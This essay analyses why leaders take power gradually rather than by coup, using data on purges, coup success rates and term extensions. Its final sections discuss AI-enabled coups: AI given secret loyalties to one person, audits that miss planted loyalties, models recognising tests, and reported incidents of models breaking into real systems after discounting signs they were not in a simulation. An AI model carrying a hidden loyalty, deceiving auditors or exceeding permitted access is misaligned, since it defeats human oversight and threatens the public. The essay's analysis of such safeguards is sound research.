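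In Poland, the Law and Justice party spent eight years bringing the courts under political control and then lost power in 2023. Its leader, Jarosław Kaczyński, stayed in parliament. Prosecutors accused the former justice minister, Zbigniew Ziobro, of misusing a fund for crime victims, and Hungary gave him asylum in January 2026. As with Uribe's ministers in Colombia, someone who had carried out the work faced more risk than the leader who benefited.

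Viktor Orbán of Hungary conceded defeat in April 2026 after 16 years in power. He had changed the constitution, the electoral rules and the courts in small, mostly lawful steps. His defeat is too recent to show what such a leader can expect after losing office. Even the one-year period that Archigos uses to record what happens to former leaders will not end until spring 2027.

Ecuador's Correa has avoided prison only by staying abroad. He left the presidency on schedule in 2017, and an ally, Lenín Moreno, succeeded him, but the two soon fell out. In 2020 a court tried Correa in his absence, convicted him of bribery and sentenced him to eight years in prison. He lives in Belgium, which later gave him asylum. Correa calls the prosecution political persecution. Even if he is right, his example supports the objection, because a leader who expects an unfair trial has as much reason to stay in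 office as one who expects a fair trial.

Sheikh Hasina of Bangladesh fared much worse. She tightened her control over 15 years, until an uprising in 2024 drove her to India. In November 2025 a tribunal in Dhaka sentenced her to death in absentia over the killing of protesters. The charges concerned her last weeks in power, not the years she had spent tightening control.

Hasina had less chance than Rajapaksa of losing power peacefully, because her government had made it so hard for the opposition to win an election. Leaders who make sure they can't be voted out may also lose their safest way of leaving office. The other ways, such as an uprising or a coup, bring much harsher punishment.

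### Getting out in time

The main reply to the objection is that many leaders leave safely, and that a leader who sees the danger can stop before it becomes too great. In Archigos, 93 percent of regular exits were not followed by punishment. That figure probably overstates how safe leaving would have been for the leaders who stayed, because leaders who expect punishment are less likely to leave voluntarily.

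Leaders can sometimes make their own departure safer. In *Dealing with Dictators*, Albertus and Menaldo (2014) studied autocrats who gave up power during a transition to democracy. Those who left behind a constitution of their own making were less likely to suffer severe punishment. A constitution can protect a former ruler by giving his allies seats in the legislature or a veto over changes to the law. But dictators strong enough to impose such terms may have been hard to punish for other reasons.

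A friendly successor is less reliable protection. Putin kept his promise to Yeltsin, but Moreno turned against Correa. Chiluba of Zambia also chose his successor, Levy Mwanawasa, after giving up his hopes of a third term. Under Mwanawasa, parliament removed Chiluba's immunity and prosecutors charged him with stealing public money. A Zambian court acquitted him in 2009, after the case had lasted for years. Giving up a third term had caused Chiluba no trouble, but it did not protect him from prosecution over his other conduct in office.

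The ability to stop is therefore most useful at the beginning. A president who withdraws a lawful bill in his first term has done almost nothing he could be punished for. After several unlawful acts, stopping keeps his liability from growing but doesn't remove it. Stopping may even put him in more danger if other members of the regime see it as weakness and start looking for a new patron.

Even so, a president has far more time to stop than a plotter, who can face prison or execution for planning alone. Some leaders never reach the dangerous stage because they are satisfied with what they have gained or lose an election first. But Freedom House (2026) reports that presidents are increasingly getting around term limits, so more of them may reach that stage.

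The advantage of taking power in small steps is greatest while the steps are lawful and the leader could still lose an election and leave office safely. It shrinks once he commits a serious crime that a successor could prosecute, and shrinks further as peaceful ways of leaving disappear. By the time he orders soldiers to close a parliament or fire on a crowd, most of the advantage is gone. He may still fare better than a colonel whose coup has failed, especially if his country has independent courts, but he can no longer abandon the attempt and carry on as before.

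## Whether the penalty deters coups and favours small steps

Failed plotters usually lose much more than leaders whose early, lawful steps meet resistance, but this doesn't show that people take small steps because they fear failure. If they do, coups should come mainly from people with little to lose or unusually good odds, and harsher punishment should make coups rarer.

### Officers who expect a purge

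An officer who expects the ruler to dismiss or arrest him has less to lose from a failed coup, so he can accept a lower chance of success than a secure officer would. Sudduth gives several examples. In Uganda, President Milton Obote tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, but most of the army stayed with Amin, who overthrew Obote in 1971. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. Musharraf's supporters refused to obey his replacement, and within 17 hours they had seized the main state buildings and arrested Sharif.

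If purges can provoke coups, a ruler who fears a coup has a reason not to purge. Sudduth uses a two-period model to argue that rulers wait to purge until their rivals are temporarily weak. In the first period, the ruler decides how severely to purge the officer corps, and the officers either launch a coup at once or wait. The purge takes time to work, because dismissed officers keep some influence over their old supporters. The officers therefore compare their chance of success now with their chance later, after the purge has weakened them.

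Suppose a coup would have a 20 percent chance of success now and, without a purge, a 40 percent chance next year. A purge that cuts next year's chance to 20 percent leaves the officers no worse off waiting than striking now, so they put up with it. A harsher purge would give them a reason to strike at once. If their chances are better now than they will be next year, they strike even without a purge.

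In the model, officers whose coup fails get nothing, but they suffer no further penalty such as execution. The model is therefore more useful for understanding when rulers purge than for understanding how much fear of punishment deters officers.

To test the argument, Sudduth used news reports on 438 leaders of 111 dictatorships between 1969 and 2003. The study counted a purge when a leader removed or demoted officers, or the ministers in charge of the security forces, because they were popular rivals, opposed the leader's policies or seemed to be plotting. Leaders carried out purges in 320 of the 3,200 years in the data, or one year in ten.

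Leaders who had taken power in a coup were most likely to purge in their first years. They had just shown that much of the army supported them, and their risk of losing power to another coup was unusually low. Leaders who had come to power in other ways purged least at first, when their risk of a coup was high. Leaders also purged more, and removed more senior officers, when their risk of being overthrown was below the usual level for their country. Sudduth estimated this risk from past coups and conditions in each country, so the estimates may not match what the rulers believed.

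These findings suggest that the officers with the strongest reason to attempt a coup often have the worst chance of success. After Gaafar Nimeiry took power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three of the officers who had helped him. One of them, Major el Atta, led a coup against him, but other officers refused to join and loyal troops defeated it. Nimeiry's government quickly executed the leaders. Amin and Musharraf won because the men who moved against them had misjudged the balance of power. A well-timed purge may provoke no coup, so the threat of a purge probably causes fewer coups than the break-even formula alone implies.

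An officer's baseline can also be low because the army is poorly funded, so it has less to lose if a coup fails and more to gain if it succeeds. *Loyalty for Sale?*, a 2013 study by Gabriel Leon, found that coups are more likely when military spending is a relatively small share of the economy, and that spending rises more after successful coups than after failed ones.

### Why about half of coups succeed

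The success rate of about one-half describes only the coups that people decide to launch. Suppose 100 groups of officers want to seize power. Ten of them have a 50 percent chance of success and the other 90 have a 10 percent chance. If only the ten with better odds act, half of the coups succeed, even though the average chance across all 100 groups is 14 percent.

Qi (Zhu Qi, the same researcher as Zhu) built a model around this kind of selection. The table uses Qi's counts for 1950 to 2023. A country-year is one country in one year, so 100 country-years could be ten countries over ten years.

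| Type of government | Coup attempts per 100 country-years | Share of attempts that succeeded |
|--|--|--|
| Military (a group of officers rules) | 17.2 | 48% |
| Personalist (one leader dominates) | 7.7 | 44% |
| Dominant-party | 3.2 | 54% |
| Monarchy | 2.4 | 56% |
| Democracy | 2.3 | 52% |

Military regimes have more than seven times as many coup attempts as democracies, but attempts succeed about equally often under both. We would expect this if plotters everywhere wait for similar odds of success, and those odds arise more often under some kinds of government than others.

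Qi's model first estimates whether a country has a coup attempt in a given year, then whether the attempt succeeds. The type of government strongly predicted attempts, but average income was the only factor Qi tested that clearly predicted success. Attempts in richer countries were less likely to succeed. Qi sees this as a sign that plotters act only when their chances look good. But with fewer than 500 coups in the data, the model could easily have missed real influences on success.

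The model's direct check for selection was also inconclusive. It tests whether unmeasured factors that make an attempt more likely also affect its chance of success. Qi estimated a high correlation, 0.709, but its p-value was 0.445, so it could easily be due to chance. The model also assumes that previous coups affect whether people attempt another but not whether it succeeds. This is doubtful, because a government that has survived several coups may have learned how to defeat the next one. An earlier draft of Zhu's thesis included this analysis of coups, but the final version examines attempts to extend a term instead.

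Countries' success rates also vary widely around the worldwide average. In Haiti 9 of 13 attempts succeeded, while in Venezuela all 13 failed. If each Venezuelan attempt had had an even chance, the chance of 13 failures in a row would have been about 1 in 8,000. Venezuela is the most extreme case in a long list of countries, so some of this may be luck, but it is hard to believe that all 13 groups had good odds. Some probably overestimated their chances, and others may not have feared failure very much.

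### Severity and certainty

Chin and Wright argue in Talking Points Memo that punishing failed plotters deters others, but they don't test this. In the break-even formula, the size of the deterrent effect depends on how confident the plotters are.

Suppose a plotter has a 65 percent chance of success, the prize and the penalty are 100 each, and he gets 20 if he does nothing. The coup is worth 30 to him on average, so he goes ahead. The government could deter him by raising the penalty to 130 or by cutting his chance of success to 59 percent. But even a severe penalty does little to deter plotters who are almost sure they will win. If his chance were 95 percent, the penalty would have to rise to more than 1,500.

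Punishment can also become more certain without becoming harsher. If 60 percent of failed plotters suffer a penalty of 200 and the rest lose nothing, the average penalty is 120. Punishing all of them would raise the average to 200. If the government still punished only 60 percent, it would need a penalty of about 333 to reach that average. A government that already executes the plotters it catches cannot punish them much more harshly, so it can raise the average only by letting fewer escape.

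*How to Bring Authoritarians to Justice* (2026) notes that in most countries, leaders who undermine democracy escape punishment after they leave office. Stokes (2023) argues that would-be dictators tend to return emboldened when nobody holds them to account, and that a credible threat of punishment may restrain them.

Brazil's earlier history fits this argument. In 1961 the three military ministers led a failed coup and never faced prosecution, according to Vanden Eynde's *Three Essays on Political Economy and Economic Development* (2012). The armed forces took power in 1964. But that coup also had strong public support, including from the major newspapers, so we can't tell whether prosecutions would have prevented it.

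It is hard to separate fear of punishment from the other effects of a failed coup. Failure can deter later challengers by showing how strong the ruler is, according to War on the Rocks' *When Failed Coups Strengthen Leaders*. Rulers also make another coup more difficult. Kyzym, in *Civil-Military Relations in the Aftermath of Coups* (2025), found that autocrats do more to divide their security forces into rival units after a failed coup, although the effect is moderate. A country may therefore have fewer coups after a brutal crackdown because potential plotters are less likely to succeed, even if they are no more afraid of prison.

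Easton and Siverson's finding about harsh purges has the same problem, because a purge also removes the people most able to organize a coup.

The evidence is better for measures that don't change the penalty. In *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), Jonathan Powell studied countries around the world from 1961 to 2000. Coups were less common where rulers had divided their forces, which makes it harder for soldiers to coordinate, and where they gave the military more resources. In the formula, dividing the forces lowers the plotters' chance of success, and giving the military more resources raises the plotters' baseline. More resources could also make a coup easier to carry out, but overall they still deterred attempts.

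### Giving plotters a way out

A harsh penalty may deter a coup but make one harder to end once it starts. Suppose plotters hold a government building but have only a 10 percent chance of winning. They value victory at 100 and defeat at -200. If they also value surrender at -200, they may as well fight on, because even a small chance of victory is better than none. If the government offers exile instead, and they value exile at -50, they should surrender unless they think their chance of winning is at least 50 percent.

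The offer could save lives, but it could also encourage the next coup. With a baseline of 20, a plotter who expects to lose 200 if he fails needs a 73 percent chance of success. If he expects the government to let him go into exile, so that he loses only 50, he needs a 47 percent chance. A government would like plotters to expect no mercy until a coup begins and then to believe its offer, but each group of plotters learns what to expect from how the government treated the last one.

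One way to reduce this problem is to offer an amnesty only to followers who give up early. Junior officers would then have a reason to desert, which would lower the leaders' chance of success without reducing their penalty. But the amnesty would also make joining a coup less dangerous, since a junior officer could change sides if the coup went badly.

It is hard to check how well such offers work because the main coup datasets record whether an attempt succeeded, but not what the government offered while it was under way. The many pardons in Shen-Bayh's African data came after the plotters had lost, so they can't show whether a promise of mercy persuades people to stop fighting. For an offer to work, plotters have to trust the ruler they have just tried to overthrow, which may be difficult unless another country guarantees their safety.

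### The best punishment for a divided army

Vanden Eynde assumes that some coups remove bad governments and asks what punishment would produce the best government on average, which may not be the one that deters every coup. In the model, one officer decides whether to launch a coup, which succeeds only if a second officer chooses to support it. Both officers care about the government's quality and about ideology. They can see whether the government is good or bad, but neither knows whether the other shares their ideology. The penalty for a failed coup is the same whether the government is good or bad.

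A second officer shares the ideology of a bad government. If he values a government with his ideology at 1.5, and bad government lowers that value by 1, keeping the present one is worth 0.5 to him. The coup leader would govern reasonably well and has an even chance of sharing the officer's ideology, so joining the coup is worth 0.75 on average, and the officer joins. If he valued ideology at 3, keeping the bad government would be worth 2 and joining only 1.5, so he would refuse.

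When ideology matters only moderately to officers, those on both sides will join a coup against a bad government, so its leader expects to succeed and has little reason to worry about punishment. A coup against a good government would attract only the government's ideological opponents and could easily fail, so a harsh penalty deters it. Severe punishment is therefore best in an army with mild divisions, provided that officers keep their political views secret.

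In a deeply divided army, the government's sympathizers refuse to join a coup even when the government is bad, because they fear that the coup leader belongs to the other side. Any coup may then fail, so a harsh penalty also deters coups against bad governments. The best penalty is therefore intermediate or low, depending on how likely the government is to be good compared with how likely a coup leader is to share its ideology.

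Vanden Eynde uses Hugo Chávez's 1992 coup attempt in Venezuela as an example of a deeply divided army. Chávez knew he had the support of about 10 percent of the army but had no idea what the rest thought, and key officers didn't back him. A later president freed him after two years. If Chávez expected such mild treatment, that may have made him more willing to try.

The conclusion about leniency depends on the assumption that a military government will, on average, be better than the bad government it replaces. Chile fits this assumption poorly. Vanden Eynde treats the 1973 coup as different factions uniting against an unpopular government, and suggests that many officers would not have supported Augusto Pinochet if they had known his views. His regime killed thousands of people. In an extension of the model, some officers belong to an extremist faction that would govern no better than a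 bad government, and deterring all coups is then usually best.

### Why coups became rarer after the Cold War

In Qi's data, the 15 years with the most coup attempts all fall between 1958 and 1991, with a peak of 18 in 1966. By contrast, Zhu estimates that the odds of an attempt to extend a term in a given year were 55 percent lower during the Cold War than after it, adjusting for the type of government and other conditions.

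The success rate of coups gives little support to the idea that plotters switched to safer methods because failure had become more dangerous. If the penalty had risen and nothing else had changed, plotters would have needed better odds, and the coups that still happened should have succeeded more often. But Capozza notes that the success rate has stayed near one-half. A steady rate fits better with fewer groups having a good opportunity than with all plotters demanding better odds, although other changes could have hidden the effect of a harsher penalty.

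*Sanctions on coup governments.* Other countries can refuse to recognize a government that takes power in a coup, or cut off its aid. This makes winning less valuable but doesn't affect plotters who fail. If sanctions cut the prize from 100 to 60 for a plotter with a baseline of 20 and a penalty of 100, the chance of success he needs rises from 60 to 75 percent. Effective sanctions should therefore also have raised the success rate of the coups that were attempted.

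Enforcement has also been uneven. The African Union bars coup leaders from running in the elections that follow, but De Bruin and Sullivan point out that leaders of successful coups and their associates have kept power through elections in Egypt and Zimbabwe. The African Union was founded in 2002, more than ten years after the last peak year for coups, so its rules can't have started the decline, though they may have helped keep the number of coups down later.

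Leaders who can point to an election or a referendum may find it easier to win acceptance at home and abroad. Zhu argues that extending a term by legal means can shield a leader from domestic opposition and foreign scrutiny for a time. This gives an incumbent a reason to change the law gradually even if he does not fear punishment.

Coup leaders also want this kind of legitimacy. The Loop's *Military coups are key to understanding contemporary autocracies* describes how military rulers since 1990 have combined coups with rigged elections and constitutional changes. After Algeria's 1992 coup, a 1996 amendment gave the president extensive power over the legislature. In Thailand, appointees of the military government wrote the 2017 constitution, which increased the influence of institutions close to the army. In both cases, gradual methods followed a coup and helped protect the power its leaders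 had gained.

*Changes in the type of government.* Many military regimes gave way to elected governments towards the end of the Cold War. At the average rates in Qi's data, ten countries under military rule would have nearly two coup attempts a year between them, while ten democracies would have one about every four years. Some of this difference arises because coups create military regimes, so a change of government alone might reduce the risk by less than these rates suggest. But the shift to elected governments could still explain much of the decline in coups without any change in the penalty.

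The spread of elected presidents could also explain part of the rise in term extensions, because a leader can break a term limit only where one exists. Zhu's adjustment for the type of government only partly accounts for this, since presidential systems can have very different term limits.

### Do small steps keep leaders in power longer?

Leaders might prefer small steps because they expect to rule for longer afterwards. Zhu's final thesis revises an earlier conclusion that they do, but the relevant chapter's introduction still contains the old claim.

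Among leaders who lasted at least 180 days, those who extended their terms stayed an average of 9.4 years past the end of their original term, while those installed by coups stayed an average of 6.6 years. The difference is statistically significant on its own, but it disappears once Zhu accounts for the type of government, the economy and political violence as they change over time. With those factors accounted for, the estimated risk of forced removal was 22 percent higher for leaders who had extended their terms and 26 percent higher for those installed by coups than for leaders who took office normally, but neither increase was statistically significant.

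This comparison may understate the advantage of a term extension. Many coups create military regimes, whose leaders were about three times as likely to lose office by force as leaders of dominant-party regimes. Adjusting for regime type can therefore remove some of the coup's effect. The 180-day rule also leaves out coup leaders who fell almost immediately, a risk a plotter would want to consider. The estimate is also imprecise, because only 20 of the leaders who had extended their terms were forced out.

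### Who can choose small steps?

A colonel can't propose a constitutional amendment or appoint friendly judges. If he wants to rule, he can launch a coup, wait for promotion, or leave the army and enter politics. A president already controls the government and has no need to overthrow it. The light penalty for a blocked amendment can't explain why the colonel chooses a coup, because he can't propose an amendment in the first place.

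The data also suggest that people use the methods their positions allow. Military regimes have the highest rate of coup attempts, but Zhu counts only two attempts to extend a term in 630 country-years of military rule. Presidential democracies had 27 in 1,642 country-years, about five times the military rate. Personalist regimes had the highest rate of term-extension attempts, with 26 in 1,308 country-years. They also have frequent coups, but the leader's rivals launch those, while the leader tries to extend his own term.

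The same person may change methods after gaining office. Zine El Abidine Ben Ali took power in Tunisia in a bloodless coup in 1987. In 2002 he used a referendum to remove presidential term limits and raise the maximum age for a president from 70 to 75. As president he had options he had lacked before the coup, which could explain the change even if he had not become more cautious.

The penalty is more likely to affect the choice of method when one person has both options. A president who wants to weaken a hostile parliament can send soldiers to close it or try to change the electoral law before the next vote. To measure the penalty's effect on that choice, researchers would need to compare presidents who had similar support in the army and parliament but faced different penalties for a failed self-coup. Comparing all coups with all term extensions mostly compares people who had different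 options from the start.

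## How AI could raise or lower a plotter's chance of success

An officer who wants to overthrow a president needs other people's help, and any of them can refuse, hesitate or reveal the plot. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could make plotters much less dependent on others. In an AI-enabled coup, a small group, possibly a single person, seizes power while AI systems do work that once needed many human supporters.

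This covers more than the coups in the datasets. A president who used AI to shut down parliament would be staging a self-coup. The head of an AI company who took over a country would fall outside Powell and Thyne's definition, because he doesn't belong to the state. Forethought thinks heads of state, military officials and leaders of the most advanced AI projects are most likely to try.

The argument depends on three claims: coups need the cooperation of many people, AI will become able to do those people's work, and a few individuals could get AI to serve them alone. Only the first can be tested against history. The other two are forecasts about systems far more advanced than those of April 2025, when the report came out.

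### Does a coup need many people?

Coups often fail because people the plotters need won't join. The commanders of Brazil's army and air force refused in 2022, and so did Major el Atta's fellow officers in Sudan. Forethought similarly argues that coups are rare in established democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

Every extra participant might also expose the plot. If each has a 3 percent chance of doing so, independently of the others, a plot with 30 people has a 40 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 86 percent for a plot with five. If a plot that stays secret has a 60 percent chance of winning, using AI to replace 25 of the 30 people would raise the overall chance of success from 24 to 52 percent.

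AI could also help plotters by reducing the number of people they need. In the model by Baker and colleagues, when the penalty for failure is three times the prize, a coup can succeed only if it needs no more than a quarter of the potential participants. A coup that needs 40 out of 100 officers would therefore fail. If AI did the work of 20 of them, the plotters would need only the other 20, and the coup could succeed even if the officers were no more willing to take risks.

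Capozza's model gives numbers much less weight than arms and command. Forethought notes that some coups have succeeded with just a few battalions because the plotters kept other forces from intervening. This could make AI more dangerous, since plotters wouldn't have to wait for a fully automated army. But replacing clerks and infantry would change little if a few human commanders could still stop the coup.

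### Three ways to replace supporters

Forethought identifies three risk factors, each of which could remove different obstacles.

| Risk factor | Obstacles it could weaken | AI it assumes | Deployment it assumes |
|--|--|--|--|
| AI that openly obeys one leader | Refusals and strikes | Able to take over the whole job of a soldier or official | Widespread in the armed forces or government |
| AI with a secret loyalty | Leaks, vetting and rival units | Able to pursue a hidden aim in many situations and still pass tests | Widespread, in institutions that don't know about the loyalty |
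| Powerful AI that only a few people can use | Rival units and public resistance | Better than top human experts at planning, persuasion, weapons design and similar work | None needed outside the AI project |

A head of state is often the formal commander of the armed forces, so he can openly ask for military AI that follows his orders without revealing any plan for a coup. In one of Forethought's scenarios, designers train military robots to obey both the law and the head of state but never settle which comes first. International tension then pushes the army to deploy the robots quickly, and the leader has a force that may carry out an illegal order. Strikes would also be less of an obstacle to him if AI can do the strikers' jobs.

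Getting to that point would take budgets, contracts and new rules, each of which legislators, judges and officers could object to. Persuading a state to adopt obedient AI would therefore look much like incremental power-seeking, even if the AI later made a sudden coup possible. But objections might not stop the adoption. In another scenario, a president goes ahead with a plan to fill the government with loyal AI even though officials resign over it.

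*Secret loyalty.* An AI system with a secret loyalty has a hidden disposition to serve one person or group against its stated purpose. Forethought thinks the most likely beneficiary is an executive at a leading AI company. Each generation of the company's AI could help build the next and pass the loyalty on, until an army adopted one of these systems without knowing about the loyalty. Few people would have to know about the plot, so few could leak it. Rival military units would offer a ruler little protection if they all relied on the same compromised AI.

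The conference paper *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* distinguishes between visible and hidden loyalties in AIs. Public scrutiny and market pressure can act on a visible loyalty, but a hidden one is meant to escape them, so finding it requires technical methods.

A group with exclusive access to far better AI than anyone else's might succeed even if the army didn't use AI. At present, building an armed force takes many people and a long time, so a government is likely to notice. If AI and robots did the work, the group could build its force faster and hide it for longer. This scenario is the most technically demanding, because the AI would have to outperform the best human experts and the group would have to keep its lead. Forethought expects the number of leading AI projects to fall as costs rise, as AI speeds up AI research, and perhaps as governments take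 control of development.

Powerful AI could also affect whether people expect a coup to succeed. Coups often succeed because they look certain to succeed. If most officers took advice from one AI system, whoever controlled it could mislead them all in the same way, whereas today each officer has to judge from what he sees and hears himself.

AI could also improve the odds that small steps succeed. Forethought suggests that a leader might use it to win elections, find gaps in constitutional protections, or enforce laws selectively against opponents, which governments often lack the staff to do. So even if AI makes coups more likely to succeed, it may not help them more than it helps gradual methods.

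### What the government can do with AI

Rulers can use AI against plotters too. Forethought treats AI surveillance mainly as a danger, because it would help a head of state target opponents, but a ruler can also use it to watch his own officers. The same system could raise a president's chance of success in a self-coup and lower a colonel's chance in a coup.

Surveillance would also produce false alarms. If an army of 100,000 people contained 20 plotters, an AI system that flagged 90 percent of plotters and 1 percent of everyone else would flag 18 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people. A ruler who purged everyone flagged would remove most of the plotters but might frighten loyal officers into a coup of their own. Using the list only to decide whom to investigate would reduce this danger.

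Buying AI from several companies can make it less likely that one disloyal system decides the outcome of a coup. Suppose an army has three suppliers and a plotter has a 20 percent chance of secretly compromising each, independently of the others. If he needs at least two of them, his chance of compromising enough suppliers is about 10 percent, compared with 20 percent if the army had a single supplier.

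But if compromising one supplier is enough, the plotter's chance rises to 49 percent, because he has three opportunities instead of one. Having several suppliers therefore helps only if the loyal forces can and will intervene. It also doesn't help if all three suppliers use the same company's AI to design their products, so Forethought recommends that several independent AI projects take part in developing military systems.

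*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, is fairly hopeful about this kind of defence because one attacker is unlikely to get into every leading AI company. If one company's model had a hidden loyalty, models from two others could check its work and notice discrepancies. But the essay also says that one company will more likely than not pull far ahead, which would leave no equally capable model to do the checking.

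A secret loyalty has to benefit somebody, so auditors can test for loyalty to a short list of suspects. The essay estimates that the list would have about 25 high-priority people, such as company heads and senior officials in rival states, or between 500 and 2,000 if it included technical staff at AI companies. If investigators trace a hidden loyalty to the person responsible, they can also stop that person from trying again. Auditors and investigators don't have these advantages when an AI system develops bad aims by accident, because nobody intended them.

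These advantages are greatest when the investigators are independent of the suspect. If the head of an AI company is plotting, the company's security team works for him, and a president who controls the security services is in a similar position. AI could therefore make coups harder for middle-ranking officers and easier for the few people who control the AI. The worldwide success rate might then hardly change, even if each group's chances changed a lot.

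### Would the systems work on the day?

A plotter can sound out a general over several years, but would find it much harder to learn how an AI system would behave during a coup, because a realistic test could expose the plot. Training can also have unexpected effects. In an experiment described in the LessWrong essay, researchers trained models to write insecure code, and the models began to produce statements endorsing violence and the enslavement of humans by AI. A plotter who tried to train a narrow loyalty into a system might make it behave badly in so many situations that everyone noticed.

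The essay's author doesn't expect this to stop a determined attacker, because in two recent studies the planted loyalties worked as intended without obvious side effects. But experiments on conversations don't show how a system would behave amid the conflicting orders and false reports of a real coup.

Current AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can be both powerful and hard to control. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation, and they discounted signs that they weren't. These incidents show that AI can do some of the work Forethought worries about, but also that a plotter is taking a risk if his plan depends on AI doing only what he intends.

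Plotters could also win the coup and then lose power to the AI they used. Forethought considers the possibility that an AI system with hidden aims of its own would help plotters take power and later take it for itself.

Accurate advice from AI might lead overconfident plotters to give up. A larger share of the remaining coup attempts would then succeed, even if AI had done nothing else to help. A rising success rate would therefore be poor evidence that AI had made governments easier to overthrow.

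A reader of the LessWrong essay questioned the word "loyalty", objecting that applications built on language models lack a person's continuity from one moment to the next, which makes it hard to say what they are loyal to. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* avoids most of this problem by defining secret loyalty in terms of behaviour. A model has one if someone has deliberately caused it to advance a particular actor's interests and the people who use or check it have not been told. But the objection still matters for a coup, because a system might favour someone in individual conversations without being able to carry out a long plan for him.

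### Safeguards as changes to the odds

Many of Forethought's proposals would put back obstacles that AI might remove.

*Refusals and leaks.* AI developers could train their systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. They could also set the systems to alert independent people when someone asks for such help. In the example above, AI raised a five-person plot's chance of success to 52 percent. If there were a 40 percent chance that the AI would end the plot by refusing or raising the alarm, the plot's chance of success would fall to 31 percent.

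The law may be unclear during a coup, when two people may each claim to be the lawful president. An AI system that refuses orders too readily could also obstruct legitimate ones, and commanders would then want to remove the restriction.

Governments could divide autonomous weapons into small groups under different officers, or require several people to approve an order to a large group. Forethought also suggests a human-controlled off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgment. If a plotter needs three people to approve an order and each independently has an even chance of agreeing, he has a 12.5 percent chance of getting all three approvals, though his chance would be much better if he had appointed them.

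Independent auditors could look for secret loyalties in a model, its training data and its training code. AI companies could give different teams control of different stages of development, so that no single executive could tamper with all of them. An audit with an even chance of finding a secret loyalty would halve the chance that a model with that loyalty reached the army. A second audit would halve it again only if it used different methods, because the same method may miss the same loyalty twice.

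If legislators, auditors and several political parties can use the same strategic AI as the president, he has less of an advantage. Forethought wants developers to make most of these planning tools public, but not AI that can design weapons, which it wants several government bodies to oversee.

A leader powerful enough to stage a coup may also be able to remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but expects many potential plotters to be opportunists, who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. Safeguards would do much less to stop someone who had already decided to seize power, though removing them would take time and might alert others.

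Forethought hoped that contracts would be especially hard to change, because a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms on its own. A dispute in the United States has since tested this. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Anthropic wanted terms barring the Pentagon from using its AI for mass surveillance of Americans or in connection with lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon insisted on access for any purpose its leaders considered lawful. It then labelled the company a supply-chain risk and ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products.

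In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the government's actions against Anthropic were illegal. About a week later, the Pentagon added OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok models to a platform that already offered Google's Gemini. Anthropic could refuse terms it disliked, and a court limited the government's response, but the Pentagon could still buy AI elsewhere. Having several suppliers reduces the danger from a single disloyal system, but it also helps a government do without the supplier that sets the strictest terms.

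### The evidence in late 2026

*AI companies.* AI agents now do much of the work of building new AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Claude writes more than 90 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its main codebase. Claude led under 1 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in February and 26 percent in August. OpenAI's research organization uses 5.7 workdays of AI effort for each day of human work.

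People also check less of this work themselves. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, and staff read about 50 of them. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that humans therefore review at most about one record in a million. Even a deliberate search can miss something. Anthropic found its fourth cybersecurity incident only after discovering that its first search had left out a set of records, and then widened the search to about 481 million records.

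This matters for secret loyalties because human employees are among the people most likely to notice tampering. In 2025 Forethought judged that it would be very hard to give a prominent AI system a secret loyalty undetected, partly because of the technical work required. AI agents can now do more of that work, but humans still set the overall direction of research and make the most important decisions, such as whether to release a model. AI companies, which have an interest in the outcome, expect AI to be able to develop its successors without human involvement in 2027 or 2028.

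*Armed forces and government offices.* The clearest figures come from the United States. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) quotes a senior defence official who said that 1.7 million of the defence department's 3 million personnel had used its AI platform. About half a million seemed to use it almost every day. A day later, the headline of Graham (2026), *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, gave a higher figure for a shorter period, so the two figures probably measure different things.

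Staff had also built 100,000 AI agents on the platform by April. The Pentagon plans to put the most advanced models on its secret and top-secret networks, though a shortage of computing capacity may slow this down. AI use is also routine outside the military. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64 percent of federal employees used AI daily or several times a week.

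These figures count the people who use AI and don't measure how many it could replace. Vincent describes the new ChatGPT service as a tool for documents, planning, logistics and administration, and the officers who use it can still refuse an order. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that advanced models also support military targeting, which is closer to the use of force but still far from the robot army in Forethought's scenarios. At present, an AI system that misled officers seems a more realistic danger than one that fought in their place.

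The evidence also comes from a country very different from the dictatorships where most coups take place. A colonel in a poor military regime may command few systems that AI could run. The regime might still buy foreign surveillance tools, and AI could then lower his chances of success before it helped him.

*Finding hidden aims.* Auditors have had some success in easy tests. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, but not to hide the sabotage, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A human auditor with an automated assistant correctly identified all five within two hours. On its own, the assistant identified only one of the three saboteurs, because its summary of thousands of conversations left out the most incriminating ones.

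Hidden loyalties are harder to find. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted loyalties to a politician in small, openly available models. Auditors who could only question the models mostly missed the loyalties, but checks of the training data exposed them. This supports Forethought's demand that auditors have access to more than the finished system. An executive who controls that access could withhold the most useful evidence, such as the training data.

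Models can sometimes recognize a test, too. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) placed models in a simulated AI company to see whether they would sabotage safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the study, reports that it found no sabotage, but that the models could reliably tell its tests from ordinary use when prompted. More recently, Pistillo and colleagues report that standard tests failed to distinguish normal models from one that researchers had trained to misbehave.

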